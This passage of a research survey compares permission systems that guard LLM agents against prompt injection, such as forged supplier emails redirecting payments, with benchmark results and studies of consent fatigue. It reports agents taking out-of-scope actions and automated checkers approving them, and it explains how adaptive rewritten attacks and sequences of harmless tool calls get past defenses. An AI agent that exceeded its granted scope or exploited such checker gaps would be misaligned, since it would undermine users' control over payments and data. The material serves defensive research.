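Even a perfect monitor will enforce a mistaken grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by keeping DelegateGuard's monitor the same and putting deliberate mistakes in its grants. With a correct grant, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and none of the legitimate tasks. When they added one outside web address to the permitted destinations, as an administrator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still blocked the other 15, in which an agent tried to use a revoked permission.

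The other mistakes did less damage to security. Granting an unneeded operation or extra delegation depth changed nothing in this test. Leaving out the permission to transmit data blocked every legitimate task, so a firm would notice that mistake quickly. An unnecessary sink causes no trouble until somebody attacks, so administrators are more likely to leave it in place. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore suggest that adding an outside sink should always require confirmation.

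### Account numbers found only in an email

The invoice is harder to handle if Marlow Print is a new supplier. The manager hasn't named an account and the firm's records don't contain one, so the account number appears only in the supplier's email. Paying either the real invoice or the stranger now requires an account number from an email. A check that treats all emails alike must either block both payments and leave a legitimate bill unpaid, or allow both and let anyone who can send an email choose where the money goes.

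Nobody has run this exact case, but the designs' rules imply these outcomes.

| Design | Payment to an account that appears only in an email |
|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | Allowed if the grant lists the whole payment service as a sink. If it lists individual accounts, the firm has no account to put in the grant. |
| AgentCap | Refused, because the recipient has no trusted source |
| IntentCap | Refused, because the request names no account |
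| Progent and Conseca | Allowed only if the model wrote a policy that permits payments to unknown accounts |

Many ordinary tasks have this problem. *Standing, Not Truth* gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to "add one dependency" (an outside software package). The agent can only get the package's name from a catalog, so a rule requiring the user to supply it makes the task impossible.

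Nicknames cause a milder version of the same problem. Ameur and colleagues tested a check that required each value to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 attacks but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or a web endpoint by another name. Their IntentFlow system avoids this by looking up such names in a trusted registry.

In a separate test on endpoints, a strict version of IntentFlow stopped every attack but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A version that allowed doubtful cases completed no more legitimate requests and let 5 of 30 attacks succeed. A version that asked the user about doubtful cases completed 28 of the 30 legitimate requests, assuming the user always answered correctly.

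Instead of trusting the email, a system can look for evidence outside it, which *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls endorsement. The system changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted only after checking it against an independent source, which for an email recipient is the user's contact book. An attacker can make the check fail but can't make it accept a value of their choice. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) make endorsement an explicit step in a small programming language for agents, so a reviewer can find every place where a program marks untrusted data as trusted. They also prove that endorsing a value doesn't weaken the separate protection for secrets. Neither approach helps if no independent source exists.

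The most practical proposal for the invoice is ROPE, which Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *ROPE*. It accepts a sensitive value from three places:

- the user's request or the user's own verified identity
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate
- protected records of the user's own activity, such as past payments

Suppose the manager says to pay the account given in Marlow Print's email. A language model that reads only trusted input records Marlow Print as a named source. ROPE then identifies the sender of each message by its authenticated address and ignores the displayed name. Even if the stranger copies Marlow Print's invoice perfectly, the message comes from the stranger's address, so ROPE rejects the account number in it.

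This means the firm has to know which email address belongs to Marlow Print instead of which account does, and for a new supplier it needs a reliable way to find that out too. ROPE wouldn't treat the firm's saved copy of the invoice as a trusted source, even if the manager named the file, unless it could trace the whole file to an authenticated sender. A thief who had broken into Marlow Print's mailbox would pass the check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted origin doesn't prove that the user wanted a value used in a particular way. An attacker might still steer the agent from one accepted account to another.

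AgentDyn is a benchmark in which agents often have to change plans as they work. On requests that named an action but left a value for the agent to find, agents with ROPE completed 44.2% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 24.2% for the best of the other defenses that stopped nearly all attacks. Attacks on these tasks succeeded 0.6% of the time with ROPE. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, so current ones would probably complete more.

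A better test of the invoice example would mix first invoices from real suppliers, genuine changes of bank details, and forgeries, including some sent from hijacked supplier mailboxes. A design would improve on ROPE if it paid more of the real invoices without paying more of the forged ones.

### Vague requests

A request to "tidy my inbox" doesn't specify whether the assistant may delete messages or only file them, or which messages matter. The user may have firm views on both and not think to mention them.

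*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these unstated rules matter. It covers Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, three coding agents with an automatic mode in which a separate checker approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or canceling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove outdated files from a range of projects. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

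The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger checker model didn't help much, and in Codex it increased wrong approvals from 77 to 82 out of 84.

The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files that are in the development area, belong to a certain user and are part of a certain component. They had the checkers judge the same actions with and without the statement. The rates without it differ from the live rates because the checkers don't always make the same decision about the same action.

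| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the statement | Authorized actions blocked, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers weren't just becoming more cautious. The agents benefited even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

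A checker also needs facts about the action's target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the owner's name may appear only in the result of an earlier search. In a common test procedure with nine models, checkers given the rules but not such results approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they were given the results too. Even with those facts, a checker can approve an action that it rates as poorly authorized. In one run, Codex's checker gave 30 medium-risk actions that rating and approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the action was reversible or small.

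These results show that a clear statement of scope works, but they don't show how to get one. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so all of them were complete and correct. Surapani and colleagues list three ways to obtain a scope from an ordinary request. The system can propose one in plain language for the user to correct, it can use approved templates for common jobs, or researchers can develop formal rules for translating requests into permissions. None yet comes with a guarantee. For the inbox, the best current option is probably a template that allows filing but not deletion and that the user can adjust.

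Some requests are vague because they leave the whole plan to a document, as when a user asks an agent to do what John's email says. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider this a fundamental limit for Conseca, which must write its policy before anyone reads the email. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reaches the same conclusion about a request to follow the instructions on the screen, because the system has nothing independent to compare them with. ROPE lets the agent take steps from the named email but still checks the sensitive values in each step. It completed one such task, in which John's email asked for changes to a code repository, while two rival defenses failed. But the benchmark had only eight requests of this kind, and all four models failed the same three, with or without a defense.

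To show progress on vague requests, researchers should collect real examples and ask the users afterward which actions they would have allowed. The system would have to work out the scope of permission without seeing those answers. The test should count how many unwanted actions the system allows, how many wanted ones it refuses, and how many questions it asks the user. It should also include users who state their rules incompletely or wrongly.

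### Harmless actions that do harm together

Most of these checks judge one action at a time. An assistant may have good reason to read the firm's customer list and to email a supplier, but it shouldn't email the list to the supplier. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that a harmless action, such as sending an email, can also become harmful when repeated enough to flood an inbox. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made up of individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

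Combining data can also make it more sensitive. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should determine the sensitivity of information an agent has assembled from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see it. A list of employees' job titles and a list of salaries by job title may each be fairly harmless, but together they could reveal what a particular person earns.

AgentCap addresses the simplest cases by forbidding an agent to hold certain permissions together. A set of n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its analysis program can check them all. The customer-service policy has eight permissions and prohibits six of the 28 possible pairs. The program checked all 28 and found no way for an agent to hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to outsiders.

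However, pairs are a crude way to describe harm. If a developer forbids a combination of three groups of permissions, AgentCap forbids every pair among them, even pairs that may be harmless. The rule also applies only to permissions that an agent holds at the same time. If expired tokens no longer count, an agent could read the customer list, wait for the token for reading it to expire, and then ask for permission to send email while the list is still in the model's context.

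Rules about sequences of actions can be more precise. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes each tool's abilities and effects as logical facts and applies rules to the task and to combinations of tools, so it can refuse a workflow even when each step looks reasonable on its own. The paper tests its task-specific rules on 20 single-action and multi-action scenarios.

Legitimate work often follows the same pattern as an attack. An agent that reads a file, converts it and sends it somewhere may be doing its job or stealing the file. *AGATE* (2026) tracks data from its sources to its sinks to catch attacks that combine several actions. In its tests, 6 of 11 harmless scenarios included at least one refusal, but the paper doesn't report how many of those tasks failed as a result.

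The best current proposal is therefore to combine rules about sequences of tool calls, like ToolGuardian's, with labels that stay on the data after a permission expires. To test it, researchers should pair each harmful sequence with a legitimate one that uses the same tools in the same order and differs only in what the user asked for. The attackers in the test should know the rules and be able to spread their steps across several agents and sessions. If the system blocks the harmful sequences and allows the legitimate ones, its decisions depend on what the user asked for, not only on which tools were called in what order.

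### Requests that change midway

People also change their minds while an agent is working. The manager might ask the assistant to pay Marlow Print and book a courier, then put the payment on hold to check the quantities. Canceling every permission would also stop the courier booking, but leaving them all in place would let the payment go through.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, offer the most developed solution. Their system, ACG, keeps a graph of what the user has authorized, what the agent has learned from reliable sources, and what follows from both. An arrow from one item to another means that the second depends on the first. If the user changes a set of items Δ, the system must reconsider

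I = Δ ∪ everything that depends on Δ

and can leave the rest alone.

In ACG's main example, a user is booking flights for two passengers and changes the date for passenger B. ACG withdraws B's old date and the flight the agent had chosen for it, but passenger A's booking remains authorized. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user had set a $100 limit, ACG prompts the user only to decide whether to raise B's limit. It accepts changes to the user's instructions only from the authenticated user, so a stranger's email announcing a change of plan would have no effect.

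Wang and colleagues tested ACG with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, for a total of 492 runs. Agents took at least one unsafe action in 75 runs without ACG and in 8 with it. The researchers also built a set of cases in which permissions or facts changed just before an action. Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 of these cases. Authorizing each action from scratch, discarding all approvals after a change, and using ACG each led to none. When the user would answer at most four questions, 25% of cases ended correctly if each action was authorized from scratch, 37.5% if all approvals were discarded after a change, and 91.7% with ACG.

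These figures hold only if a developer has correctly listed which items depend on which. If the courier booking depended on the payment and nobody had recorded that, ACG would leave the booking in place. In the airline and retail tasks, a language model played the users, and in the other cases the researchers wrote the users' responses in advance. Real people make changes that are harder to interpret, such as "actually, use the other one." A more demanding test would have real users revise their requests in their own words while attackers planted false revisions in the documents the agent read. It would count how often the agent acted on withdrawn permissions and how often it lost valid ones.

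## What stricter permissions cost in usefulness and approvals

Asking the user about every doubtful value or change works only if the user keeps answering carefully. If the system refuses instead, it will block some legitimate work, and people may then switch it off. Whether strict permissions protect anyone therefore depends partly on how often they interrupt or block work.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

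Most published figures on this trade-off come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill in a particular file. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting and hides the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read. The first version had 629 attacked cases, and version 1.2.2, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used to test AgentCap, has 949.

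Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's answer and what changed in the simulated accounts. A language model doesn't do the scoring, because the planted instruction could mislead it too. There are three scores:

- Completion without attack is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent finishes.
- Completion under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it still finishes the user's task, without harmful side effects.
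- Attack success is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refused every request would block every attack but complete no tasks, so security and task-completion scores should be read together. A defense can also raise task completion under attack, because a hijacked agent often fails to finish what the user asked for.

### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran two models with and without AgentCap. They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked cases.

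| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Completion under attack, without and with AgentCap | Change in completion without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | −2.0 points |

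The paper's summary emphasizes that completion under attack fell by at most 4.18 percentage points, with GPT-4o on InjecAgent. But most requests in a real firm involve no attack, so the losses without an attack, shown in the last column, probably matter more. The largest is 7.2 points, or seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of three tasks could be chance. When Costa and colleagues ran FIDES five times on AgentDojo's banking tasks without policy checks, its completion rate had a margin of 10.8 points either way. The drops in attack success are much too large to be chance.

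Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o on the same AgentDojo cases. Without an attack, the agent finished 79 of the 97 tasks with no defense, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Under attack, it finished 74.88% of tasks with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent, while the two systems stopped about the same share of attacks. But GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during each task, while AgentCap's designers wrote theirs by hand for each of the four settings. The comparison may therefore mainly show that people wrote better policies than GPT-4o.

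### Results for FIDES and Progent

Costa and colleagues reported a larger loss of usefulness for FIDES in 2025. Their figures, for GPT-4o without attacks, also include an ordinary agent that has to obey the same policies. The last row weights each setting by its number of tasks.

| Setting | Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
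| Office suite | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All | 97 | 82% | 41% | 52% |

FIDES recovers some of the usefulness lost to the policies, but its agent's task completion rate is still 30 points lower than an unrestricted agent's. No genuine attack succeeded against the FIDES agent, compared with 152 against the unrestricted one.

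Some of this loss comes from the model. GPT-4o confused the names of the variables that FIDES uses to hide untrusted text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. A better model can't recover the rest, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

The evidence on Progent conflicts. Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut attack success with GPT-4o to 1.0% and kept completion steady, but the AgentCap comparison found a loss of 13 tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had restored two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues excluded as unrealistic. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports another test, with hand-written policies and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded in any setting tested, and under attack the agent finished 88.5% of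 office cases but only 59.7% of banking cases. Completion varies so much between settings that a single rate for a system is a poor guide to how it would do at a particular firm.

### Known tasks and fixed attacks

AgentCap's designers wrote their policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, then froze them before testing, which kept them from adjusting the policies to the results. But they knew what the agent would have to do, while a firm writing a policy doesn't know what its staff will ask for months later.

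Strict permissions can block legitimate tasks that no one foresaw. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees cut completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models already resisted the attack, so in these cases the list reduced task completion with no measurable benefit.

Testing with fixed attacks can make a defense look better than it is. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote each planted instruction, told only whether its last attempt had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of the five defenses that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, only Progent withstood the rewritten ones. Its rules apply to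 tool calls, not to the text the agent reads.

Nobody has published a similar test of AgentCap. Rewording alone shouldn't defeat its source check either, but a determined attacker would look for the unbound arguments and unlabeled fields that have already let through some fixed attacks on GPT-4o.

### Running time and policy writing

Checking a call takes little time compared with the hundreds of milliseconds or more that a language model needs to produce a response. Tran-Truong and colleagues measured one to two microseconds per decision for DelegateGuard, and *Delegation Without Trust* reports about 2.6 microseconds for its broker. Both figures exclude the time spent on the rest of the request. AgentCap is slower because it signs and verifies tokens, but it would add only about 15 milliseconds to a task with 100 calls.

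A design takes more time or processes more text when it uses a language model for security. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that hand-written policies add very little time, but that having a model write them makes Progent about as slow as designs that rebuild the agent or use a model to check its actions. CaMeL, which splits the work between two models, used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

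For most firms, the bigger burden will be the staff time needed to write and maintain policies. To write AgentCap's policies, its designers had to give every tool an action, a resource and a list of permitted purposes. They then had to decide which arguments needed a trusted source, which fields a stranger could write in, which steps had to come first and which permissions were dangerous together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't say how many hours this took. A new tool or a renamed field can later require the policies to change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for a similar reason. A wrong grant can also let attacks through or stop legitimate work.

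Language models can help sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, but not yet reliably enough to do it alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools this way, including many deliberately hard cases, and compared its labels with those of three people. With the model's labels, a user's rule against one kind of action would have let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others.

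### Approving each action

Many products avoid detailed policies by asking the user to approve each action. NIST warns that this leads to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to a login attack in which someone sends a victim repeated sign-in requests until the victim approves one without thinking.

The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in an experiment Anthropic paid for, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 professional testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session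 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with consent fatigue, and other studies also suggest it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

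People did better in Yan's study, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The study took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of those seven. They may have caught more than Anthropic's testers did because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. The actions were also very different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

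Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which should have spared them from deciding under pressure. They blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of those actions. They saw fewer prompts, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting rules. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it suggests that letting users write their own permissions won't help much if most of the rules postpone the decision.

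### Automated checks and approved plans

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a language model review actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. In an earlier Anthropic test, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested Claude Code's checker. An automated check may therefore be better than a tired person at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but it still has trouble with limits the user never stated. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

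Another option is to approve a whole plan at once. NIST mentions "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. For the March invoice, the assistant might propose to look up Marlow Print's account in the supplier records, pay it $2,400 once, and do nothing else. The manager would approve the plan, and an enforcement point would refuse any other payment.

People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, many of the plan rejections may have nothing to do with security, since a user can reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

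Some tasks can't follow a fixed plan because the sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this category, 16 of them in banking and Slack. For these, the agent would have to ask for approval partway through. That may not happen often, because in Progent's tests only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions and needed approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments, and the approval rates for Claude Code suggest that many real reviewers would be less careful.

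### The case for convenience

People will work around security measures that slow them down. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path." In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. If people do a share b of their work outside the strict system, the overall rate of successful attacks is

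A = b × p₀ + (1 − b) × p₁

where p₀ is the rate without the system and p₁ is the rate with it. For AgentCap with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, p₀ was 33.23% and p₁ was zero. If people bypassed it for a quarter of their work, the overall rate would be 8.3%. A looser system that let 5% of attacks through, but that everyone used, would be safer once people bypassed the strict one for more than about 15% of their work. This assumes that attackers are equally likely to target work inside and outside the system.

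A firm doesn't have to be equally strict about everything. It could let the assistant search and draft freely, pay known suppliers up to a limit, and ask the manager only about a new account number. The manager would then get few enough requests to read each one, and they would come when a mistake could cost the most.

### A field study

Most of the evidence on how people handle approvals comes from simulations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, compares four approval screens using 960 decisions that 80 volunteers made about an agent's proposed actions. Anthropic has data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and people who choose auto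 mode may do different work.

Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning teams at several firms to different permission systems for at least six months. One group would approve individual actions by an agent with standing credentials. A second would give the agent narrow permissions for each task under policies the firm wrote itself, and a third would use the same permissions but approve whole plans. The teams would do their normal work, including tasks nobody foresaw when writing the policies. Separate testers would send them harmless imitation attacks and change tactics whenever one failed.

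The researchers should count finished tasks, successful attacks, approval prompts and the hours spent writing and repairing policies. They should also check for shared passwords and disabled checks, and keep the teams that used them in their original groups, because dropping those teams would hide the main drawback of an inconvenient system. Strict permissions would be worth adopting widely if the teams using them finished nearly as much work, rarely bypassed the controls and lost less to the imitation attacks. If many teams went back to sharing passwords, firms would do better to reserve the strictest rules for payments and other actions they can't undo.
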